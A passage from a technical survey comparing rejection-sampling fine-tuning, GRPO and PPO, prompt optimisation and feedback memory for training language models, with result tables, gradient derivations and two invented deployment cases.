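| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | Not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, and the claim that rejection sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning rests on this result. But RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to ordinary SFT. Its loss is therefore PPO's objective with an advantage of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so it belongs with reinforcement learning.

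Plain RAFT scored 4.0 points below GRPO on Qwen and 2.5 below on Llama, but it achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen and 84% on Llama. It also matched PPO on Qwen. This is encouraging for teams that can run SFT but not reinforcement learning.

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and finished slightly behind. A hundred rounds require roughly 410,000 sampled answers, so a team that can't sample that many might stop while RAFT++ is still ahead.

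In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models and judged RAFT less favourably. They trained the models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The table gives averages over five English mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No further training | RAFT | GRPO |
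|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |

(The paper gives 13.4% for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2%.)

On the smallest model, RAFT collapsed within 20 steps into very short answers. It improved the other two models but finished 1.1 and 1.3 points behind GRPO. For the larger Qwen model, GRPO's lead grows to 2.9 points without AMC23, where RAFT scored 25% and GRPO scored 20%, a difference of two problems out of 40. With the same model, GRPO also led by 4.9 points on two Chinese mathematics tests, while RAFT led by 0.4 points on two science tests.

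Carrino and colleagues conclude that learning from wrong answers is indispensable, which seems too strong for the two larger models, where RAFT produced most of the gain in English mathematics. Their version of RAFT was also unusually likely to train on wrong answers. As they describe it, it keeps the highest-ranked answer to every problem, and a wrong answer could earn 0.1 points for its format, so the model would train on a wrong answer when all eight were wrong. Such problems would normally be discarded by a verifier.

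### A controlled test on counting problems

The most careful of these comparisons is *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026). Chaudhry asked whether GRPO's advantage comes from its training objective or from the prompts it effectively learns from. GRPO learns nothing from problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning might do as well if it skipped them too.

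The task was to carry out a short series of operations on a range of integers. One of the harder problems is to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and find the lower median. The filters leave 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. Their squares are 64, 256, 576, 1,024, 1,600 and 2,304, which become 46, 652, 675, 4,201, 61 and 4,032 when reversed, so the answer is 652. A program can generate as many such problems as needed and check every answer exactly.

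Chaudhry trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-4B-Base with three sets of prompts. One had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. The third, the curated set, had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

GRPO ran for 300 steps, drawing eight answers to each of eight problems per step, for a total of 19,200 samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 192 answers per problem from the base model and trained on every correct one. This also gave 19,200 samples for the easy and mixed sets, but 14,016 for the smaller curated set. Both methods used the same verifier and the same limit of 4,352 tokens per answer, and each ran with three random seeds.

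Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling more than GRPO, to rule out a badly tuned baseline. He tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each set, 27 runs in all, and used a single published recipe for GRPO. But each combination was scored on only 100 validation problems, where a result has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the search could rule out bad settings but couldn't reliably identify the best one.

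The base model answered 67.3% of 300 test problems correctly when it chose the most probable token at every step.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points | Smallest possible lead, allowing for cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 7.8 |

GRPO beat rejection sampling with every set of prompts and every seed. Answers that hit the token limit counted as wrong. GRPO's models wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often, in up to 10% of test problems. The last column gives GRPO's smallest possible lead, calculated by counting all of rejection sampling's cut-off answers as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong. Doubling the token limit at test time increased GRPO's lead on the curated set to 15.0 points.

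Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before any training. The prediction that curating the prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage turned out to be wrong. Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the full mixed set, but that difference is small enough to ignore, because evaluating the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Mixed problems seemed to help rejection sampling, by 3.7 points over easy ones, but this is also near the limit of what the experiment could detect.

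Chaudhry added the comparisons on easy and mixed prompts after seeing the test results. But they are the only two with equal numbers of samples, and they show that GRPO's extra samples on the curated set can't account for its lead.

Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of these, models trained by rejection sampling solved 23.3% to 29.7%, and GRPO models solved 40.7% to 58.0%. With mixed prompts, hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain over the base model. All the trained models scored between 92% and 97% on easy problems, so a test of only easy problems would have shown little difference between the methods.

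Neither method increased coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On 100 test problems, coverage was 98.0% for the base model and 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models. The base model's score left almost no room for improvement, so the test couldn't have shown whether GRPO can teach a model to solve new problems. GRPO did make the model more reliable. With random sampling, the average success rate per attempt was 42.5% for the base model, 51% to 54% after rejection sampling and 70% to 77% after GRPO.

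Formatting explains some of those increases. A GRPO model rewarded only for ending with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, succeeded in 60.3% of sampled attempts, more than any model trained by rejection sampling. When it always produced the most probable token, its accuracy was 63.7%, lower than the base model's. A model trained on random rewards fell to 47.7%. GRPO's gain therefore depended on rewarding correct answers, although each of these controls was a single run.

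Chaudhry also tried rejection sampling in three rounds, each time sampling 64 new answers per curated problem from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from 0.2 to 6.2 points. The three-round version also trained for more steps on more answers, so fresher samples may not explain the whole gain.

On the mixed prompts, training with rejection sampling took 7.0 GPU-hours, compared with 27.1 for GRPO, not counting the initial sampling. With the search for good settings and the evaluations included, the totals were nearly equal, at 31.0 and 32.0 GPU-hours. A team that already knows good settings would keep most of the saving.

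### How far the counting result reaches

The experiment is limited to one artificial task and one base model, with at most 100 training problems in each set. On problems harder than those in training, with wider ranges and more operations, GRPO led by 3.0 to 8.3 points, but so many of its answers hit the token limit that Chaudhry draws no conclusion. On GSM8K, GRPO led by only 1.4 to 1.8 points, and the model rewarded for format alone did as well as the others trained with GRPO.

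The rejection-sampling recipe was fairly weak too. It had no cap on answers per problem, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set came from hard problems. A cap like Singh and colleagues' might have helped on those problems, which accounted for nearly all the difference between rejection sampling and GRPO. A single round of training barely changed the model's main test score, so GRPO's lead over rejection sampling was about the same as its lead over the original model.

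These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT experiments drew new answers from the latest model in every round and had hundreds of thousands of problems to choose from. Five of their rounds used more samples than an entire run in Chaudhry's study. Together, the studies suggest that rejection sampling can come fairly close to GRPO when it keeps sampling from the latest model on a large set of problems, but may do much worse when it uses a large batch of answers drawn once from the base model on a hundred problems.

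### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

For methods that leave the weights unchanged, the nearest comparison involves prompt optimisation. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that turns feedback into general instructions, much like lessons in a feedback memory. The difference is that GEPA puts them all in one fixed prompt and doesn't search a store for each request. The procedure is:

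1. Start with a simple prompt and a set of example tasks, some of which are set aside for choosing between prompts.
2. Pick a prompt from the candidates so far. GEPA favours prompts that do best on many individual tasks, even if their average is unremarkable, to avoid settling on one approach too early.
3. Run the prompt on a few tasks. Record the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
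4. Have a language model work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If it does better, score it on the tasks set aside and add it to the candidates.
6. When the sample budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the tasks set aside.

In one example, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The starting prompt was a single sentence listing the inputs and the output. The optimised prompt is several hundred words long and includes advice such as looking for the wider region when the first search found only a small parish.

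GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average, and by up to 20%, across six tasks with Qwen3 8B. The tasks included mathematics, instruction following and questions that need several searches. GRPO used 24,000 samples, while GEPA used as few as about 700, or one thirty-fifth as many.

GEPA's saving in samples is impressive, but the comparison with GRPO doesn't hold compute or information equal. Agrawal and colleagues define a sample as one run of the system plus its scoring, so they don't count calls to the model that rewrites the prompt. GEPA also receives written feedback, while GRPO receives only a number. GEPA is designed to use this extra information, but the result therefore combines the value of the feedback with the value of the search.

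GRPO might also have improved with more training. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that recent work with GRPO often uses hundreds of thousands of samples, so 24,000 may be too few to show its best performance. Their results support GEPA for teams with small budgets or no access to the weights, but don't establish which method would do better with a large budget. GEPA's longer prompt also adds to the cost of every request, which matters more as traffic grows.

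The later papers *Learning, Fast and Slow* and *P^2O* both run GEPA alongside reinforcement learning to improve the prompt and the weights together. Such experiments can show whether optimised prompts add something to reinforcement learning, but they can't replicate GEPA's original result unless they also test the prompts without training the weights.

### Missing comparisons and combined results

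These studies omit some useful comparisons, most notably one between feedback memory and reinforcement learning. Tablan and colleagues, for example, compared their customer-service agent with the same agent without memory, and Ferraz and colleagues compared retrieval with SFT. A better test would give GRPO and a feedback memory the same tasks and verdicts, then measure both on new tasks.

Scheurer and colleagues had no PPO baseline, so ILF still needs to be compared with RLHF in an experiment where people write the comments and judge the answers. In the closest experiment, by Hübotter and colleagues, SFT on successful rewrites slightly outscored GRPO on programming tasks. Unit tests checked those rewrites, so the result is weak evidence about summaries or advice.

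Chaudhry lists two versions of rejection sampling that the counting experiment left out, one with a cap on answers per problem and one that draws new samples at every step. Testing both against GRPO with the same 19,200 samples would show how much of the gap better rejection sampling can close.

The table below summarizes the main results. A negative lead means the method without reinforcement learning did better. The paired figures for Havrilla and colleagues come from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

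| Study | Task and model | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning | Lead of reinforcement learning, in points unless marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Instructions, human judges, LLaMA 7B | Expert iteration, 45.7% | PPO, 55.1% | 9.4 |
| Dubois and colleagues | The same | Best-of-n, 50.7% | PPO, 55.1% | 4.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Summaries, pessimistic reward model | Best-of-64, 39.2% | PPO, 40.8% | 1.6 |
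| Havrilla and colleagues | GSM8K after SFT, Llama 2 | Expert iteration, 48% and 53% | PPO, 46% and 51% | −2 and −2 |
| Havrilla and colleagues | GSM8K without SFT, Llama 2 | Expert iteration, 31% and 40% | PPO, 32% and 41% | 1 and 1 |
| Havrilla and colleagues | SVAMP without SFT, Llama 2 | Expert iteration, 58% and 69% | PPO, 44% and 52% | −14 and −17 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT, 52.3% | GRPO, 56.3% | 4.0 |
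| Xiong and colleagues | Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | RAFT, 25.9% | GRPO, 28.4% | 2.5 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 0.5B | RAFT, 8.7% | GRPO, 25.6% | 16.9 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 1.5B | RAFT, 36.0% | GRPO, 37.3% | 1.3 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Mathematics, Llama 3.2 1B | RAFT, 19.0% | GRPO, 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Chaudhry | Counting, easy prompts, Qwen3-4B | Rejection sampling, 65.9% | GRPO, 74.3% | 8.4 |
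| Chaudhry | Counting, mixed prompts | Rejection sampling, 69.6% | GRPO, 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Chaudhry | Counting, curated prompts | Rejection sampling, 66.9% | GRPO, 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Chaudhry | Counting, curated prompts | Three rounds of rejection sampling, 70.1% | GRPO, 77.8% | 7.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Conditioning on comments, 38.7% | GRPO, 38.4% | −0.3 |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming, Qwen3-8B | SFT on successful rewrites, 42.7% | GRPO, 41.2% | −1.5 |
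| Agrawal and colleagues | Six tasks, Qwen3 8B | GEPA, prompt only | GRPO | −6% on average |

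## Why the methods match or fall short, and how to choose

In direct comparisons, rejection-sampling fine-tuning sometimes nearly matches reinforcement learning and sometimes scores ten points lower. With a verifier, both methods can start with the same step, so the difference must come from what they do afterwards.

### One step in common

Suppose a verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The policy's solve rate on a prompt is $p = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is

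$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the plain policy gradient. A developer estimates it by sampling $G$ answers and averaging the term in brackets. Wrong answers contribute zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

An SFT step on the correct answers moves the weights in this same direction.

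SFT on correct answers matches a policy gradient only if the answers come from the current policy, the developer keeps every correct one, and training takes a single step before sampling again. After that step the policy has changed, and SFT leaves out the probability ratio that PPO uses to correct for the change. Chaudhry's single-round models took between 1,664 and 6,920 steps on answers drawn once from the base model, so only their first step matched a policy gradient.

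### What a baseline adds

GRPO also uses the wrong answers, because it computes advantages with the group's average reward as a baseline. If a share $q$ of the group's answers is correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | Rejection sampling, each success | Rejection sampling, each failure |
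|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 1 | 0 |

When seven of eight sampled answers are correct, GRPO mostly lowers the probability of the one failure. Rejection sampling raises the probability of all seven correct answers, as strongly as it would on a difficult problem.

Subtracting a fixed baseline $b$ doesn't change the average direction of the update, because probabilities add up to 1 and so $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log \pi] = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$, but it does change the noise. If the gradients for different answers are about the same size and mostly unrelated in direction, the noise is proportional to the average squared weight. For a problem with a solve rate of 7/8, this is 0.88 without a baseline and 0.11 with one. At a solve rate of 1/4, it is 0.25 without and 0.19 with. A baseline therefore helps most on problems the policy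 solves almost every time.

### Fresh samples

The most likely explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest policy. Rejection sampling came close to GRPO when it also sampled from the latest policy, and three rounds of resampling closed about 30% of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment. However, the rest of that gap combines the effects of several differences, including that reinforcement learning also learns from failures and refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three.

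Fresh samples also change which problems the policy learns from. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, 26% to 29% of GRPO's groups had eight identical rewards in the first 25 steps, and 61% to 70% did in the last 25. As the policy masters the easier problems, they drop out of the update and it learns from the rest. A dataset filtered once at the start can't adapt like this, which may be why curating the prompts didn't help rejection sampling.

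### Learning from failures

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is a filtered form of supervised training. Their derivation assumes rewards of 0 or 1, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, drops the KL penalty and ignores clipping. GRPO's objective then becomes a weighted sum, with terms that raise the probability of correct answers and terms that lower the probability of wrong ones. This is a fair description, but ordinary SFT has no terms that lower the probability of wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that SFT on successes is equivalent to GRPO.

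Their experiments separate the two parts. Every method in the table samples from the current policy and uses a Qwen2.5 model. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Trained on | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Failures only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
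| Both, equally weighted | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |

GRPO beat training on successes in three of the four columns, by 17.9 points in the last. Training on both successes and failures reduced that gap to 5.5 points, which is still too large to call the method equivalent to GRPO. Training on failures alone worked surprisingly well on GSM8K. Lowering the probability of wrong answers shifts probability to whatever else the model might write, which helps only if enough of that is correct. On Countdown, the untrained models almost never succeeded.

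Xiong and colleagues found that training on wrong answers can also do harm. A plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones averaged 24.2% on Llama, below even ordinary RAFT. Most of the improvement came from dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong, and a version that also dropped prompts with four correct answers matched GRPO on both models. This fits the math, since giving every answer to a prompt the same weight has no effect on average and only adds noise. But subtracting the group average also gives those prompts zero weight, and doing that alone didn't help, so the experiment doesn't fully explain GRPO's advantage.

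Training on failed answers may help mainly by keeping the model's answers varied. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ quickly lost entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are, and then improved more slowly. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept entropy steadier and improved later results, even though the training data still contained no failed answers. Developers who use rejection sampling should therefore try to preserve variety before concluding that they need to train on failed answers.

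Training on failures can also make answers longer. If the loss divides an advantage of −0.58 by the answer's length, each token's penalty is a tenth as large in a 1,000-token answer as in a 100-token one. Samineni and colleagues found that wrong answers grew much longer when training included failures, but not when it used only successes. Chaudhry's GRPO models also wrote longer answers, even though their loss didn't divide by each answer's length, so that division can't be the only cause.

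### Hard prompts and missing answers

GRPO's formula gives hard problems only slightly more weight, although most of its gain in Chaudhry's experiment came from them. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies $\nabla p$ in an average first update, with eight samples per problem.

| Solve rate | Keep every success | Average the successes within each problem | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
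| 1% | 1 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

GRPO gives a problem the model solves 1% of the time only 1.4 times the weight of one it solves 50% of the time, because most groups of eight samples contain no success. Averaging within each problem, as Yao and colleagues did with RAFT, favours hard problems much more than GRPO does. Xiong and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation, which creates GRPO's uneven weights, made little difference once they had dropped prompts whose samples all received the same reward.

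The calculation also shows that an excess of easy answers does little damage in the first update, because the gradients from correct answers to a nearly mastered problem mostly cancel out. The damage comes on later passes over the same answers, when the policy starts learning their exact wording, most of which comes from easy problems. Capping the number of answers per problem and making fewer passes should both help.

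With either method, a model learns nothing directly from a problem it never solves. Samineni and colleagues' smallest Llama model scored 0% on Countdown before training and after every kind of training they tried. Training on other problems can sometimes help a model solve one it used to fail, and fresh samples will then include its first successes. But if the model solves none of the problems, the developer needs rewritten answers, a stronger model to write answers, or easier problems.

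### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training through a reward model usually beats training directly on human comparisons, given that both use the same data. In theory they needn't differ. Suppose direct training produces the policy $\hat\pi$, and a reward model learns exactly the same preferences, so that its score is $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy $H$ then maximises

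$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)] + H(\pi) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

and the best choice of $\pi$ is $\hat\pi$ again.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that DPO consistently worked better on newly generated pairs than on the original human comparisons, even with the same starting model and settings. They trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries. For each new pair, the policy generated 25 summaries and a reward model picked the best and worst. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from having more samples.

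Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The comparisons are enough to learn a good judge, and training then only has to search among policies that score well with a simple judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which is evidence that judging is simple here.

They tested the explanation by removing the difference in difficulty between writing and judging. With two-word summaries, which are barely harder to write than to judge, the new pairs improved the win rate by only about a point. With a reward that counted words shared with a hidden reference summary, where judging requires knowing the reference, the new pairs didn't help at all.

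These results support the explanation, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave less room for any kind of improvement. A reward model that can't see the reference is also a poor scorer, which would remove the benefit under almost any theory.

DPO turns a policy into a scorer by comparing an answer's probability before and after training. Such scorers often rank answers less accurately than ordinary reward models. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that these scorers can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one proposed explanation for the weaker rankings. In one experiment, a model learned to recognise routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but couldn't generate a single correct route. Razin and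 colleagues attribute the weaker rankings to overreliance on particular words. Their findings undercut part of Swamy and colleagues' account, though they also show that direct training can produce a model that ranks answers well but still generates poor ones.

For choosing a method, the most important limit of Swamy and colleagues' argument is that their better procedure used no policy gradient. It sampled answers, scored them and trained on the ones it selected, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. The argument therefore supports training a scorer and using it on fresh samples, but it gives no particular reason to choose PPO.

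### Why fresh samples reduce forgetting

Fresh samples also seem to reduce the alignment tax. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using many settings for both SFT and GRPO. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved old abilities much better, even without a KL penalty. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained policies on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting between language-model runs.

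Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the model only on its own fresh successes, and it forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. When they used a method that learns from failures but takes its answers from a fixed set, the model forgot about as much as it did with SFT. Using fresh samples therefore matters more for limiting forgetting than learning from failures does.

They also proved that restricting the original policy to its correct answers, as filtering does, gives the smallest KL divergence from that policy of any distribution that contains only correct answers. That divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 25%, this is the 1.39-nat limit on best-of-n.

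*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that one round of rejection sampling caused more forgetting than the proof would imply. Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on the original model's own correct answers, forgot more than GRPO models with similar gains. The proof describes a whole distribution, whereas a dataset contains only a few answers from it. A model that memorised one 200-token answer whose tokens each had an 80% probability would move 45 nats, not 1.39. Drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, and this is much easier than sampling at every step. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but those models never reached the same accuracy on the new task.

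### How much a comment can tell a model

The usual argument for written feedback is that it carries more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. A verdict carries at most one bit on average, and only 0.08 bits if the policy succeeds 1% of the time, because the result is nearly always "wrong". If a labeller wants one of 1,000 possible changes to a summary, they can name it in one comment. Finding it through yes-or-no questions would take at least ten, even if each answer ruled out half the possibilities. Comments should therefore help most on problems that the policy rarely solves, where it has few successes to imitate.

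But the information in a comment is useful only if it is correct and new to the model, and the model can act on it. ILF's refinements improved a good deal even without comments, so the model could already make some of the changes suggested in the comments. Comments also take longer to collect than comparisons. They describe what to change but not how much the change matters, which a developer needs to know when two improvements conflict.

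Swamy and colleagues' experiment shows a more basic weakness in the argument, which is that the amount of information in feedback doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. Training with a reward model worked better than training directly on the comparisons, even though a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it.

### When a memory is enough

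A memory entry changes what the model tries to do, while training can also change how well the model does it. If a user always wants "at least 18" to include 18-year-olds, a model that can already write the right query needs only a reminder. In Chaudhry's counting problems, the prompt already lists every operation, so there is no missing rule to store. The base model often carried out the steps incorrectly, and GRPO made it more reliable. Retrieved examples can convey some skills that are hard to describe, but only if the model can imitate them.

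To find out which errors a feedback memory could fix, a developer can take 50 failures, write the best possible instruction for each by hand, and try again with that instruction in the prompt. A memory could fix the errors where the model now succeeds, but better retrieval won't help with the rest.

Feedback memory also helps only if errors recur. Suppose 60% of errors repeat an earlier one, the search finds the right entry for 85% of those, and the entry fixes the answer 70% of the time. The memory then prevents about 36% of all errors. If only 10% of errors repeat, it prevents about 6%, and even a perfect search would raise that only to 7%.

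### Choosing by conditions

| Condition | What to measure | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the scorer | Trusted quality of its top pick as the number of samples grows | If quality rises, select answers or use reinforcement learning. If it soon falls, improve the scorer first. |
| Success rate of the base model | Accuracy on one attempt and coverage on 16 | A wide gap suits rejection sampling. Coverage near zero calls for rewritten answers or a stronger model. |
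| Form of feedback | What people or programs already provide | Verdicts can filter answers directly. Comparisons can train a reward model. Comments suit ILF or a memory. |
| Recurrence of requests | Share of recent errors that an earlier correction would have fixed | A high share suits a memory, and a low share suits training. |
| Budget | Number of future requests, and whether the team can run reinforcement learning | Best-of-n suits low traffic. High traffic justifies training. |
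| Need to undo a change | How quickly a wrong or outdated lesson must go | If it must go within minutes, use a memory. |

A separate LoRA adapter makes training easier to undo, because a developer can remove the adapter and get the old model back. But removing one lesson from an adapter trained on hundreds still requires retraining.

When rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both look suitable, it makes sense for a team that doesn't already run reinforcement learning to try rejection sampling first. The samples, scorer and tests will still be useful if rejection sampling falls short. Going straight to GRPO makes the most sense when the verifier is reliable, hard problems matter most and the training set is small.

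### A model that writes database queries

In this invented case, a team has an 8-billion-parameter model that turns questions into database queries. The team has 2,000 training questions with known results, and the model handles 50,000 requests a month. On 300 other questions, the model is right on 55% of attempts and solves 85% of the questions within 16 attempts.

The verifier runs each query on a test database and compares the result with the known one. The team reads 100 approved queries and finds four that passed by luck, including one with "age > 18" that passed because the database contained no 18-year-olds. It adds records to the database that expose these errors. The team can't use best-of-16 to answer users' questions, because new questions have no known result for the verifier to check against. Handwritten instructions raise accuracy only to 58%, so a feedback memory won't solve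 the problem either.

The 30-point gap between accuracy and coverage makes rejection sampling a good first choice. The team plans three rounds. In each round, it will sample 16 new answers per question, keep at most four distinct successful ones, and train on the resulting data once. The three rounds require 96,000 answers in total, about as many as users request in two months. The team decides in advance to switch to GRPO if the third round adds less than two points while coverage is still at least ten points above accuracy.

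Accuracy rises to 63%, 67% and then 68% over the three rounds, with coverage at 84%. The model can still solve many questions that it usually gets wrong, but rejection sampling has nearly stopped helping. The team therefore continues with GRPO from the third-round model. For training questions that no attempt has solved, an engineer comments on 50 failed queries, and a refining model rewrites the queries. The team adds the rewrites that pass the verifier to a short SFT run before starting GRPO.

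### An assistant that answers tenants' emails

In another invented example, a letting agency drafts 3,000 emails a week with a commercial model whose weights it can't change. Staff correct about 200 drafts, usually with a short comment. Fees and rules change every few months, and no program can check whether a reply is good.

In one week, 140 of the agency's 200 corrections apply 25 recurring rules, such as which repairs the tenant has to pay for. The other 60 have little in common. The agency puts all 25 rules in the prompt and reruns the 140 failed drafts, which fixes 109 of them. It also tests similar emails that didn't need correcting, and the rules introduce errors in 3% of those, or nine of the roughly 300 such emails each week. Weekly corrections should therefore fall from 200 to about 100.

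The agency chooses the feedback memory. It has only 25 rules, so every prompt includes the full list without a search, and a second model call checks each draft against it. When a fee changes, a staff member edits one line. Moving to an open model and training it with ILF would cost far more, and the next fee change would make some of what the model learned wrong.
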